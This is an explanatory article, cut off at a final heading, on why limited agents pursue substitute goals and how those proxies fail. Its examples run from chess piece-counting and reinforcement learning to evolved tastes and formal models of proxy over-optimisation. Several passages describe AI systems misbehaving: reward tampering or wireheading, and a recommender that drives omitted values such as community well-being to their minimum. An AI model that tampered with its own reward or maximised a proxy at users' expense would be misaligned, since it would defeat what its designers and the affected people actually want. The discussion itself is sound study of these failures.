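# Substitute goals in limited agents: why they arise and how they come apart from what they stood for

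## What a substitute goal is

A substitute goal is a goal an agent pursues in place of the standard that ultimately determines its success, because it cannot measure or compute that standard directly. For example, animals pursue food, warmth and sex, while natural selection favors those that reproduce more. Engineers give a learning machine a simple score to accumulate when they want it to clean an office or win a game. Biologists, psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers study why substitution helps a bounded agent, meaning one with limited computation, memory, information or foresight, and when pursuing the substitute stops improving results by the original standard.

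### A chess program that counts pieces

Chess has an exact standard of success, since every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. In principle, a machine could find the best move by tracing every line of play to its end and working backwards. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side allows roughly a thousand continuations, and a game of 40 moves per side allows about $10^{120}$. He calculated that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move.

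Shannon's remedy was to stop the search after a few moves and score the position reached. The core of his scoring formula is the count that beginners learn:

$$f = 9(Q-Q') + 5(R-R') + 3(B-B'+N-N') + (P-P') + \dots$$

The letters stand for the numbers of queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns on one side, and the primed letters stand for the other side's. Smaller terms cover weak pawns and freedom of movement. The program picks the move that leads to the highest score, assuming the opponent will reply to lower it.

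Suppose Black is a chess program that counts only material and looks one move ahead for each side. White sets the Légall trap: 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 d6 3. Bc4 Bg4 4. Nc3 g6. Black's bishop now attacks a knight that stands in front of the white queen. White takes a pawn with the knight anyway, leaving the queen open to capture.

Black has two tempting captures. If the bishop takes the queen, White can win back the most material by taking the bishop, which still leaves Black five points ahead. If a pawn takes the knight instead, the white queen takes the bishop and Black is one point behind. The program takes the queen, but White does not recapture.

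| Move | Black's material minus White's |
|---|---|
| White's knight takes the pawn on e5 | −1 |
| Black's bishop takes the queen | +8 |
| White's bishop takes the pawn on f7, with check | +7 |
| Black's king goes to e7, its only legal move | +7 |
| White's other knight goes to d5, checkmate | +7 |

Black's score jumps by nine points on the move that loses the game, and Black is seven points ahead when the mate arrives.

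A program that looked two moves ahead for each side, and recognised checkmate, would have declined the queen. But a deeper search can still miss what lies beyond its limit, and it takes much longer. Shannon estimated that searching three moves for each side requires about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at a microsecond each. He included checkmate in the formula by giving the king a value of 200, more than everything else on the board combined, but that term helps only when the mate lies within the search. He granted that the formula's other principles have "only a kind of statistical validity" and that counterexamples probably exist to all of them. Counting pieces is still useful because the side with more pieces usually wins.

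### The selecting process and the agent

In this example, winning is the *true evaluation*, the final standard for whether the play was good. The material count is a *proxy*, a quantity used in place of the true evaluation because it is easier to compute. Because the program chooses its moves by the count, the count is also its substitute goal.

Shannon also sketched a way to automate the choice of proxy. A higher-level program would vary the terms and coefficients of the formula and keep the values that won the greatest percentage of games. He thought the methods then available were impractical, but the sketch shows the two levels needed to understand substitute goals. The upper program is the *selecting process*, which applies the true evaluation, games won, but never moves a piece. The lower program chooses the moves using only the formula. Even with the best possible coefficients, it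 could still take the queen in Légall's trap, because the coefficients that work best over thousands of games can be wrong in this one.

In biology, the selecting process is natural selection, and the true evaluation is *genetic fitness*, an organism's contribution of gene copies to later generations. *Inclusive fitness* also counts the organism's effects on the reproduction of its relatives. A gene that leads an animal to feed its sister's young can spread because the sister has a better than average chance of carrying the same gene. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, stresses that natural selection means differences in reproduction that result from differences in design. If lightning kills one of two identical twins before it breeds, the difference in their reproduction doesn't result from a difference in design.

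An animal can have a design that spread because it increased reproduction without having any goal that refers to reproduction. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, trace the confusion between these two levels to a resemblance between natural selection and some mechanisms inside animals. Both work by feedback. Selection makes designs that reproduce more become more common, while the mechanisms steer behaviour towards a state that the animal represents. This resemblance makes it easy to infer that animals strive for fitness because selection favours it. But selection has no foresight and represents nothing. It is a record of which designs left more copies.

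### Inborn rewards, learned predictors and adopted measures

Substitute goals come in three kinds, which differ in what can correct them when they go wrong.

Sweetness is an inborn reward. An animal likes the taste of sugar without first learning that sugar supplies energy, and it learns to repeat whatever produced that taste. Engineers build the same arrangement into machines with reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error. The designer writes a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each situation, and the agent tries to make its total as high as possible. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on the field, includes the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot receives 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. If the people in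 the office wanted quiet instead, the robot could not learn this from collecting cans, because experience teaches it only how to earn the reward. The designer would have to change what the robot is rewarded for. Natural selection makes that kind of correction to sweetness, over many generations.

A learned predictor stands one step further from the true evaluation. The *value function* is a learned estimate of the future reward to be expected from a situation. In the simplest case, where a task ends at some time $T$, the quantity to be estimated is

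$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T \mid S_t = s\right],$$

the average total of all later rewards $R$, given that the agent is in situation $s$ now. The can-collecting robot earns nothing while it drives home to recharge. A full battery nevertheless has a higher value than a low one, because the robot can then search without risk of being stranded. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same book, call rewards primary and values secondary, since without rewards there would be nothing to predict. It is values, all the same, that guide the choice of action. Money works in much the same way for people. Nobody is born wanting banknotes, but they reliably precede food and shelter, and people come to work for them.

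An agent can also adopt a measure on purpose. A chess beginner who has just learned that a queen is worth nine points may decide to play by the point count for a while. The beginner still knows that the count is meant to help them win, and will readily give up the queen if they see that doing so forces checkmate in two moves.

The same piece count can play any of these parts, but some are more dangerous than others. Sutton and Barto argue that a chess agent should receive reward only for winning, because an agent rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces even when that loses the game. The count is much safer as a learned predictor. *Learning to Play Chess* describes a program called KnightCap that began with the ordinary piece values and every other coefficient in its formula set to zero. It then played opponents on internet chess servers and adjusted the formula by nudging each evaluation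 towards the ones that came after it. Its rating rose from 1650 to 2150 in three days and 308 games. The outcomes of games could correct the formula because KnightCap's learning was based on winning, not on material. KnightCap could still fall into a trap that lay beyond its search, but its training did not favour taking pieces over winning.

### Organisms as adaptation-executers

The best-known wording of the biological version of this distinction comes from Tooby and Cosmides, who write in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is an inherited mechanism that selection built because it helped ancestors to reproduce. They argue that these mechanisms, together with present circumstances, produce an animal's behaviour, and that selection cannot tailor that behaviour to the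 particular situation the animal is in. Some of the mechanisms do pursue goals, but these are goals such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant". Tooby and Cosmides also doubt that any computational system could even contain the goal of maximising fitness, but the rest of their argument does not depend on this stronger claim.

Tooby and Cosmides illustrate the difference with a woman salting her eggs. Someone who regards people as fitness-maximisers will ask how the salt increases her fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how that mechanism suited the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago.

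The biologist Austin Hughes, whom Tooby and Cosmides quote, objected to explaining present behaviour by past advantages, which he thought methodologically weak. He wanted biologists to explain widespread behaviour by what it contributes to inclusive fitness now. His objection has some merit, because researchers can measure present conditions but mostly can't measure those of the Pleistocene. But a match between behaviour and current fitness still needs explaining. On Tooby and Cosmides' account, the match holds only as far as present conditions resemble past ones in the respects that the mechanism behind the behaviour relies on, so changed conditions can break it.

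In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, applied the phrase to taste. He argues that human taste buds directed our ancestors to sugar and fat when calories were scarce. Calories are now plentiful in rich countries, but our taste buds have not changed. Ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than any ancestral food, so it tastes better to us than the food our bodies need. *Adaptation Executors*, a later summary by Yudkowsky and Grognor, adds that if taste tracked fitness, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, but this doesn't happen.

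The chocolate example is good evidence that tastes do not adjust when what is good for the eater changes, but it is weaker evidence about fitness. Yudkowsky argues that chocolate leads to weight gain, then to fewer dates and fewer children, but he offers no data for the last steps. A taste can damage health without reducing the number of surviving offspring, and only population studies can settle whether the taste for chocolate reduces it.

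A reader objected in the comments on the essay that the phrase confuses *why* a system acts with *how* it acts. On this view, calling an animal an adaptation-executer is like calling the chess computer Deep Blue an instruction-executer. Deep Blue maximises the value of its position by executing instructions, and animals maximise their *expected* fitness by executing adaptations, though the expectations are wrong in an unfamiliar environment.

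The objector is right that the two descriptions are compatible. Other commenters replied that Deep Blue computes the value of its position and chooses moves accordingly, whereas nothing in an animal computes fitness. They added that if "maximises expected fitness" also covers people who deliberately stay childless, it is consistent with any behaviour. The Deep Blue comparison also weakens the objection, because Deep Blue maximises a score for positions, which is itself a proxy for winning. The objector conceded this by saying that any such maximiser works on some internal representation of fitness. Because that representation can differ from actual fitness, anyone who wants to predict the agent has to know the representation.

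An intelligent agent can understand why it has a substitute goal and still pursue the substitute. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, the essayist Scott Alexander observes that evolution gave him hunger, and he worked out for himself how to get cheese by opening a fridge. He also understands that his sex drive exists because it led to reproduction, but this does not make him want reproduction instead. The popularity of contraception suggests that other people are similar. Alexander does want children, but someone who cared about gene copies would also want to donate to hundreds of sperm banks, and he does not. He concludes that liking children is another substitute goal, perhaps a more robust one.

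### How a proxy comes apart from its target

The taste for sugar illustrates the first way a proxy can fail, which is through *a change in the environment*. The mechanism still works as it did, but the cue it relies on no longer comes with the benefit.

A proxy can also fail in an unchanged world, because *the agent pursues it too hard*. When a chess agent rewarded for captures plays weakly, capturing pieces and winning go together. A version with a more powerful search but the same rules and reward could find lines of play that the weaker one never reached, in which it captures nearly all its opponent's pieces but loses the game. In practice the two kinds of failure overlap. Ice cream is new to the environment, but it exists because people went looking for whatever tastes best.

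*The agent can also tamper with the signal*, raising its own reward without bringing about what the reward stood for. Researchers call this reward tampering or wireheading. In the kind of computer Shannon described, the score of a chess position is a number in a memory box, and a program that could write to that box could set any score without moving a piece. The textbook theory rules this out by assumption. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as part of the environment, where the agent cannot change it arbitrarily, because that computation defines the task. They also note that natural and artificial learners presumably compute their rewards inside their own bodies. There the assumption can fail, as when an electrode stimulates an animal's reward circuits directly.

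Formal models and simulations can show that each of these failures follows from stated assumptions. Experiments on brains, clinical cases, and field and population studies provide evidence on whether the failures happen in real animals and people. The argument for expecting the same failures in trained AI systems rests partly on an analogy with evolution, and is only as strong as the similarity between training and natural selection.

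## Why a limited agent can do better with a goal that is not its true one

An agent that could foresee every consequence of every action would not need a substitute goal, because it could choose directly by its true one. The case for substitutes starts from how much work it would take a limited agent to choose this way.

### The cost of exact choice

Decision theory has a formula for exact choice. Suppose an agent acts for $N$ time steps, and at each step it receives a sensation $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. Its utility function $U$ gives a number to every possible sequence of sensations. Its beliefs $P$ give the probability of each sequence for any course of action. At time $t$ the agent takes the action that makes

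$$\sum_{s_{t+1},\dots,s_N} U(s_1,\dots,s_N)\,P(s_1,\dots,s_N \mid a_1,\dots,a_N)$$

as large as possible, assuming that it will choose its later actions by the same rule. In other words, it goes through every future it might experience, weights the utility of each by its probability, and adds them up.

The formula is simple, but its sum has very many terms. With $S$ possible sensations and $A$ possible actions, there are $S^N$ sequences of sensations and $A^N$ sequences of actions over $N$ time steps. A straightforward calculation goes through $N$ steps for every pairing of the two, so it takes about $N \cdot S^N \cdot A^N$ steps. For ten sensations, ten actions and five time steps, that is $5 \times 10^{10}$ steps, which would take 50 seconds on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. If the agent looks ten time steps ahead, the count rises to $10^{21}$, which would take the same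 computer about 30,000 years.

A better algorithm can save much of this work by reusing results, especially if the future depends only on the present situation. But the number of distinct situations is usually enormous too, as in chess.

### The best program for a given machine

To work out what a designer should aim for when exact choice is out of reach, Russell and Subramanian compare four standards in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. Such agents don't exist outside trivial environments, because choosing takes time. A "calculatively rational" agent eventually finds the action that would have been right when it started thinking, but a chess program of this kind might take $10^{50}$ times too long. A third kind of agent also weighs, before each decision, whether more thinking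 is worth the time. This weighing takes time as well, and it is often a harder problem than the original one.

Russell and Subramanian prefer a fourth standard, *bounded optimality*. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best in its environment, out of all the programs its hardware can run. The standard applies to the whole program, so individual actions can be mistakes. A chess program that falls into Légall's trap can still be bounded-optimal if every program that avoids the trap would play worse in other games or run out of time.

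This can also be written as a formula. Take a designer with utility function $U$ and beliefs $P$, who must pick a machine from a limited class $C$. Each machine has an internal state $x_t$, a rule $T$ that updates the state after each sensation, and a rule $A$ that turns the state into an action. The designer picks

$$\arg\max_{(A,T)\in C}\;\sum_{s_1,\dots,s_N} U(s_1,\dots,s_N)\,P(s_1,\dots,s_N \mid A(x_1),\dots,A(x_N)).$$

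We call the resulting machine *rationally shaped*. The utility function $U$ belongs to the designer. The machine contains only $T$ and $A$, neither of which has to refer to $U$.

If a machine is on a line with a reward at the far left and a punishment at the far right, the best program is "go left", which needs no senses, memory or goal. If the reward is instead in the middle of a grid, the machine has to sense which side of the middle it is on, but a fixed response to each sensation is enough. Learning becomes worthwhile when the machine can discover something its designer doesn't know, such as which of two levers gives more reward. With more computing power, the machine can also model its surroundings and plan. This progression ends with the exact formula. Extra computing power usually brings diminishing improvements, which may be why insects with tiny brains persist alongside mammals.

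Bounded optimality doesn't by itself imply that the best program will contain a goal, since a long list of fixed responses might do as well. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, explain why such a list fails for animals like us. The actions that secure food or status change too fast for mutation and selection to keep up. A goal keeps working through these changes because it doesn't specify which actions to take. Investing in one's future once meant clearing fields and may now mean learning to program in C++. No gene could have favoured buying breakfast at a drive-through, but genes can make it pleasant to stop being hungry, and a person can work out how to get food.

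If people can work out that driving will get them breakfast, why don't they simply want descendants and work out that eating breakfast helps?

### Feedback that comes too rarely

In 2001 the economist Arthur Robson argued that a substitute goal can help an agent learn. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, summarise his argument as a problem of small samples. Robson's agents have to learn from experience which foods are most useful where they live. Valuing only descendants would give them too few results to learn from, so it helps if they also value consuming certain nutrients, because then each meal gives them a result.

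Suppose each child has a 50% chance of surviving on one diet and a 55% chance on another. To have a good chance of detecting this difference by counting survivors, a parent would need about 1,500 children on each diet. No parent has that many, but a lineage does over many generations, and a difference of this size matters a great deal to selection. People who happen to enjoy the better diet leave more surviving children, so their taste for it spreads without anyone noticing why.

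Robson and Samuelson, citing the same work by Robson, note that computing how every action affects fitness would be overwhelming, and that events such as the birth of a healthy child are too rare for an agent to rely on trial and error instead. A learned value function can credit a delayed reward to the actions that led to it, but only if the reward comes often enough to learn from.

Robson's argument explains why a useful goal should produce frequent results, but not how much an animal should like food compared with other things. Samuelson and Swinkels address that second question.

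### A taste that corrects a mistaken belief

In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, an agent decides once whether to accept or refuse an option, such as a chance to eat. It succeeds if it survives long enough to reproduce, which happens with probability $p$ if it accepts and $q$ if it refuses. Both probabilities vary from case to case, since food may be scarce or a rival may be guarding it. The agent estimates $p$ and $q$ from imperfect signals, and these estimates are written $\hat p$ and $\hat q$.

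The agent gets a utility of 1 from success, 0 from failure, and an extra $y$ from the act of eating itself. It therefore eats whenever

$$y + \hat p > \hat q.$$

If $y$ is zero, the agent eats only because it believes that eating will help it succeed. Selection acts on $y$, since agents with different tastes succeed at different rates. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the most successful taste satisfies

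$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,p - q \mid \hat p - \hat q = -y\,\right] = 0.$$

When the agent's taste for food is at the strength that gives it the highest rate of success, eating and refusing must be equally good on average in the cases where the agent is exactly torn between them. If eating were better in those cases, a slightly stronger taste for food would lead the agent to eat and raise its rate of success.

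So $y$ should be zero if the agent's beliefs are right in the cases where it is torn between options. On this account, a taste makes up for a mistake in the agent's beliefs. An agent that understands what food does for it needs no taste for food, however valuable food is. Similarly, an agent that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship itself.

In one of their examples, a forager can always see exactly how safe it is to go for food. This safety, $p$, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the forager stays hungry, its chance of success is always one third, but it doesn't know this. Its impression of that chance is a random number between 0 and 1, and it trusts this impression as much as it trusts what it sees.

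Without a taste for food, the forager eats whenever $p$ is higher than its impression. Suppose $p$ is 0.4 and its impression is 0.6. It stays hungry, which is a mistake, since the true chance without food is only 0.33. With a taste for food worth one third, it compares 0.73 with 0.6 and eats. The taste also causes errors. If $p$ is 0.2 and the impression is 0.5, the forager eats when it should have refused. But a taste of one third prevents more harm than it causes, and Samuelson and Swinkels show that one third is the best possible value.

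The middle column shows the success rates averaged over all cases. The right-hand column shows what happens if the world changes so that staying hungry succeeds two times in three.

| Forager | Success if hunger succeeds 1 time in 3 | Success if hunger succeeds 2 times in 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No taste for food | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Taste for food worth 1/3 | 52.5% | 59.9% |
| Always eats | 50.0% | 50.0% |
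| Knows the true chances | 55.6% | 72.2% |

The forager that values food for itself does better than the one that values only success, and closes a little under half of the gap between that one and a forager that knows the truth. The improvement comes from combining a taste for food of the right strength with what the forager can see, since always eating is no better than having no taste for food at all.

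The best $y$ can differ from zero even when the agent is right on average about both options. Samuelson and Swinkels give an example in which it is negative, because the agent's errors don't cancel out in the cases where it is torn between the two. The example answers the objection that the forager is simply too optimistic about going hungry, since its impression averages one half and the truth is one third.

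A more serious objection is that selection could have corrected the beliefs instead. The model rules this out by assuming that the agent has a single rule for turning signals into estimates and must use it for both reliable and useless signals. Samuelson and Swinkels defend the assumption by comparing what each change would take. A mutation can make people like carrots a little more just by adjusting a taste. For people to choose carrots for the right reason, they would have to be born knowing about vitamin A, its effects on the body, and how those effects influence reproduction. A summary of even our present knowledge of nutrition would run to thousands of pages. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that the assumption is obviously too strict if taken literally, but their argument only requires an animal's rules for forming beliefs to be coarse compared with the variety of situations it meets.

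The model also helps explain temptation. Someone deciding whether to go hunting may have good information about this season's dangers, so selection should leave that decision largely to their judgement. Someone with a steak in front of them may think that food is plentiful and there's no need to eat, but famines can follow many good years, so this judgement is less reliable. One fixed liking for steak can't suit both decisions. Samuelson and Swinkels show that an agent does better if leaving a visible steak uneaten also makes it feel worse. For instance, if eating a steak adds 0.2 to the agent's utility and leaving a visible one uneaten subtracts 0.3, the pull towards eating is 0.5 at the table but only 0.2 when the agent is deciding whether to hunt.

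People may want to avoid seeing food they'd rather not eat, and feel worse for having resisted it. In this model, such conflicts would have arisen among our ancestors too, because they improved decisions. People often blame them instead on a mismatch between ancient tastes and modern shops.

### Which goods an agent should value for themselves

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, start from a similar division of knowledge but remove the faulty reasoning. The individual in their model lacks some of the facts but is fully rational in the sense used in Robson's (2001) survey, which means that the individual maximises utility using all the information available.

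They divide the relevant information into two parts. One part, $s$, consists of features of the world that stayed constant over evolutionary time, such as the fact that fatty food is a good source of energy. The other part, $t$, consists of local facts, such as where the prey is today. The individual observes only $t$. Selection has had time to fit the utility function to $s$, but can't fit it to $t$ in advance.

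Two simple solutions would work in principle. If individuals were born knowing $s$, they could just maximise their expected offspring. Or the utility function could include a separate instruction for every possible value of $t$, which would make the individual an automaton. Rayo and Robson consider both unrealistic, and look for a utility function that depends on $s$ but not on $t$. Writing $x$ for the action and $y$ for the number of offspring, adjusted for quality, they prove that one of the form

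$$U = y + \alpha(x, s)$$

leads the individual to the action that would be best given both kinds of information. The proof needs some conditions, mainly that a change in the world which makes more of one action worthwhile does so for all of them. Unlike Samuelson and Swinkels' forager, this individual loses nothing by its ignorance.

Their simplest example shows how the extra term works. Let $x$ be the amount of some food that a person eats, and suppose fitness falls with the square of the distance from the ideal amount. The evolutionary record suggests that the ideal is $s$ and local evidence suggests $t$. The best choice is a weighted average, $\lambda s + (1-\lambda)t$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the total precision that comes from the evolutionary record. Rayo and Robson find that the utility function

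$$U = y - \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}(x-s)^2$$

produces exactly this choice. Say the record points to 10 units and local evidence to 6, and both are equally reliable. The best choice is 8. Someone who wanted only offspring would eat 6, since that is where their own evidence points. But with these preferences they also dislike departing from 10, and the two considerations balance at 8. If the record were three times as precise as the local evidence, the dislike would be three times as strong and they would eat 9. They end up acting on a fact that they don't know.

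The strength of a preference therefore depends on how good the inherited information is compared with the individual's own, as well as on what is at stake. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island. They think rivers are the greater danger, because a hiker crosses so many of them, yet hikers worry more about polar bears. Large animals with fangs were dangerous to nearly all our ancestors, and there is rarely a good reason to approach one. Whether to cross a river depends on the river and on what is on the other side, so hikers can decide better by looking than by relying on inherited fear.

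### A coarse scale with a moving reference point

In the models so far, an agent can feel any difference in utility, however small. Luis Rayo and Gary Becker dropped this assumption in a 2007 model, which Robson and Samuelson describe and build on. Rayo and Becker assume that feelings have an upper and a lower limit, and that an agent can't reliably tell two nearly equal feelings apart. They also assume that the best action depends on circumstances too varied for inherited instructions to cover.

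Suppose that feelings run from 0 to 1 and that the agent can't notice a difference smaller than 0.05. If the possible outcomes run from 0 to 100 and feelings follow them evenly, the agent can't distinguish two options unless they differ by at least 5. If its present options all lie between 60 and 70, and its whole range of feeling covered just this interval, it could notice a difference of 0.5. But if bad luck then left it with options between 20 and 30, they would all feel equally bad on that scale, so the range of feeling has to move with the agent's circumstances.

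Feelings are more useful for comparing present options than for recording how well off the agent is. When someone's prospects improve, they soon need their full range of feeling to compare the new options, so they can't keep feeling better about everything than they did before.

Robson and Samuelson extended the model to two periods, in which early choices affect later ones. Total fitness is

$$z = \underbrace{f_1(x_1)+s_1}_{z_1} + \gamma z_1 + f_2(x_1,x_2)+s_2.$$

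Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two choices, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are their expected effects, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are luck, and $\gamma$ is the extent to which early success carries over. Robson and Samuelson work out which utility functions would lead to the fittest choices. As the agent's errors of discrimination become very small, the best function for the second period gives 1 if

$$z > (1+\gamma)z_1 + f_2^*$$

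and 0 otherwise, where $f_2^*$ is the expected effect of the best choices. The threshold includes $z_1$, so it rises with the agent's earlier success. An agent that chooses well in the second period passes it only if $s_2$ is positive, which happens half the time no matter how well the first period went. (Real people are not always either blissful or miserable. Robson and Samuelson show that the sudden jump becomes a staircase if some circumstances are known only to the agent.)

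In the first period, however, the threshold can't depend on $z_1$. The agent chooses as if a better first period would make it happier later, but the threshold then moves. Robson and Samuelson use this to explain a 1998 result by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman. People who think about moving to California expect to be much happier there, mostly because of the weather, but Californians are no happier than other people. Psychologists distinguish the *decision utility* that leads someone to move from the *experienced utility* they get from living there.

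In this model, people would choose worse if they predicted their feelings correctly. Suppose $x_1$ is an investment between 0 and 1 that takes away $x_1^2$ now and brings an expected $2x_1$ later, if the second choice is a good one, and let $\gamma = 1$. Expected fitness is then $2x_1 - 2x_1^2$. The agent that mispredicts its feelings invests one half, the best amount, for a fitness of 0.5. The agent that predicts them correctly knows that its later threshold will cancel out whatever the investment took away, so it considers only the later benefit. It invests everything and gets a fitness of zero, the same as if it had invested nothing.

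Robson and Samuelson's result is about fitness, and they see no reason why conscious beings ought to maximise fitness.

### What the models assume and how to test them

All of these economists treat evolution as a designer and work out which utility function it would choose. This is a shortcut for a process that Robson and Samuelson describe, in which the type with the highest expected fitness comes to dominate, provided that mutation produces enough variety and a type's fitness doesn't depend on how common it is. Samuelson and Swinkels add that small changes in taste are enough to reach the best value in their model, because success rises steadily towards a single peak. This account is plausible for a taste for salt, but much less so for status and sexual attraction, which several of the papers use as illustrations, because the payoff from pursuing a mate or a rank depends on what everyone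 else is doing.

The assumption of a stable environment matters even more. In the right-hand column of the forager table, where staying hungry becomes the safer choice, the taste for food lowers the forager's success from 66.7% to 59.9%, a larger loss than the gain it brought before. Selection would eventually turn the taste into a mild aversion, but every generation until then would do worse because of it. Rayo and Robson accept that their mechanism may no longer be optimal in modern conditions, and mention contraception. The models also don't cover the harm an agent can do by pursuing a proxy too hard, because their agents never discover options beyond those the taste was selected for.

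These models also differ from real animals in that their agents still value the true goal. Samuelson and Swinkels' forager values reproductive success, and Rayo and Robson's formula includes a term for offspring. Strictly speaking, the models explain why an agent would value food *as well as* its true goal. Rayo and Robson point out that the formula can be rewritten without a separate term for offspring, but the agent must then value combinations of actions and circumstances in just the right proportions. Robson's argument about rare feedback better explains why an animal would not have the true goal at all.

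The only outside test of Samuelson and Swinkels' model among these works is a simulation in Korb and Brumley's *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?* (2015). Korb and Brumley accept that utility fills the gap between an agent's beliefs and the truth, but they object to a further claim they attribute to Samuelson and Swinkels, that an action's utility is therefore unrelated to its fitness. Their simulated agents chose between two actions by Samuelson and Swinkels' rule and passed on their tastes with small mutations. Across individuals, utility and fitness were positively correlated when the agents underestimated an action, negatively correlated when they overestimated it, and roughly uncorrelated when they were accurate.

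The correlations have the signs the theory predicts, but they are tiny. The largest were about 0.012 in size, so differences in utility account for about one part in 7,000 of the differences in fitness. It is also doubtful that Samuelson and Swinkels ever made the claim. They write that highly valuable options will tend to carry high utility, and give fleeing from dangerous animals as an example.

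Korb and Brumley also suggest that feelings evolved before the ability to predict, so that good actions felt good from the start. When they let tastes evolve from the beginning and beliefs only from step 150, the average taste for an underestimated action reached 0.84, compared with 0.40 with the order reversed. But tastes had all 501 steps to evolve in the first case and 150 fewer in the second, which alone could explain much of the difference. The chances of success were also fixed within each run, a case that Samuelson and Swinkels set aside as trivial. If one action is always better, any sufficiently strong taste for it works equally well, so the simulation doesn't test whether selection finds the right strength. Simulations that select reward functions by fitness in varied environments come closer to testing this.

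Much of the models' appeal comes from facts that people knew before the models existed, such as that food on the table is hard to resist, that moving to California disappoints, and that bears are frightening. Someone who already knows the answer can often find constraints under which it is optimal. Rayo and Robson's account of fear has this weakness. Experiments from the 1980s had already shown that monkeys quickly learn to fear snakes by watching another frightened monkey, but hardly ever learn to fear flowers. Their model fits these results, because in it an individual should copy others more readily where the inherited information is more precise. A stronger test would be to rank a new set of objects in advance by how consistently they endangered the monkeys' ancestors, and then check whether monkeys learn to fear the higher-ranked objects more readily.

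Samuelson and Swinkels' model similarly predicts that, of two equally nourishing foods, animals should have a stronger taste for the one whose benefits they more often underestimate when they are undecided. This would distinguish the model from the simpler view that tastes follow nutritional value. To test this, a researcher would have to measure both what a food does for fitness and what the animal expects it to do, and those expectations are hard to measure in any species that can't talk.

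Robson and Samuelson propose the most practical test of their model. Under the model, people who learn to pay more attention to how they will actually feel should act more patiently, giving more weight to later results and less to immediate pains and pleasures. This is surprising, because someone who learns that the pleasure of a better house or job soon fades might well decide that it isn't worth saving for. An experiment could teach a random half of its participants how quickly feelings adapt and compare how much the two groups save. A fall in saving would count against the model, although Robson and Samuelson warn that the effect could be subtler when choices extend over more than two periods.

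## When maximising a proxy lowers the true value

Samuelson and Swinkels' forager suffers from its taste for food only when the world changes. A proxy can also do harm in a stable world if the agent becomes good enough at maximising it. A teacher who prepares pupils for a test may at first teach them more, but later teach them only what is on the test. This is an example of *proxy failure*, in which raising the proxy further lowers the true value, the number the true evaluation would give the result.

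### Proxies that leave something out

The owners of a video site might care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of what they watch, and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the owners tell their recommendation system to increase only revenue and engagement. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses this example to illustrate a general model of what happens to the things left out of a system's objective.

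In the model, the state of the world is a list of numbers $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each feature that people care about. The true value $U(s)$ increases with each feature. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also increases with each feature. Feature $i$ cannot fall below a lower bound $b_i$. The agent changes the world little by little to increase a proxy, which depends on only some of the features and increases with each of those.

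Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state as the agent maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy omits ends at its lower bound. To see why, suppose the proxy includes revenue but omits community well-being, and well-being is still above its lower bound. The agent can then lower well-being a little, which frees some resources without changing the proxy. It can spend those resources on extra revenue, which raises the proxy, so the proxy was not yet at its maximum.

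The agent will lower well-being if it can use the same resources for something that counts towards its proxy, even if it has nothing against well-being. The proof assumes that lowering an omitted feature always frees something useful. If people in a happy community also watched more adverts, the system might have to keep them happy to earn the revenue, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

The theorem also doesn't show that the final state is bad. That depends on how much the omitted features matter.

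### A world of happiness and beauty

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, works through a case with two features, which could be happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. The true value is $x + y$. Neither feature can go below zero, and a state is affordable if

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

Each extra unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before, so it is better to have some of both. The best state has $x = y = \log_2 10 \approx 3.32$, with a true value of about 6.64.

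Suppose nobody can measure beauty, so the agent maximises $x$ alone. It ends with $y = 0$ and $2^x = 19$, which makes $x$ about 4.25. The true value is then also about 4.25, which is a fall from 6 if the world started at $(3,3)$ but a rise from 4 if it started at $(2,2)$.

The model does not specify the route, but an agent that starts at $(3,3)$ might use up the spare resources before reducing beauty.

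| State | Proxy: happiness | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Start, with beauty at 3 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up, beauty still at 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| Beauty cut to 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Beauty cut to 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| Beauty cut to 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every step, but the true value peaks early and then falls. Gaining the last quarter of a unit of happiness means losing two units of beauty. An agent that starts at $(2,2)$ and also uses its spare resources first reaches a true value of 6, with happiness at 4 and beauty still at 2. It then follows the same path, and its true value falls to 4.25. This is slightly more than it started with, but much less than if it had stopped at 6.

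### How much the omitted features have to matter

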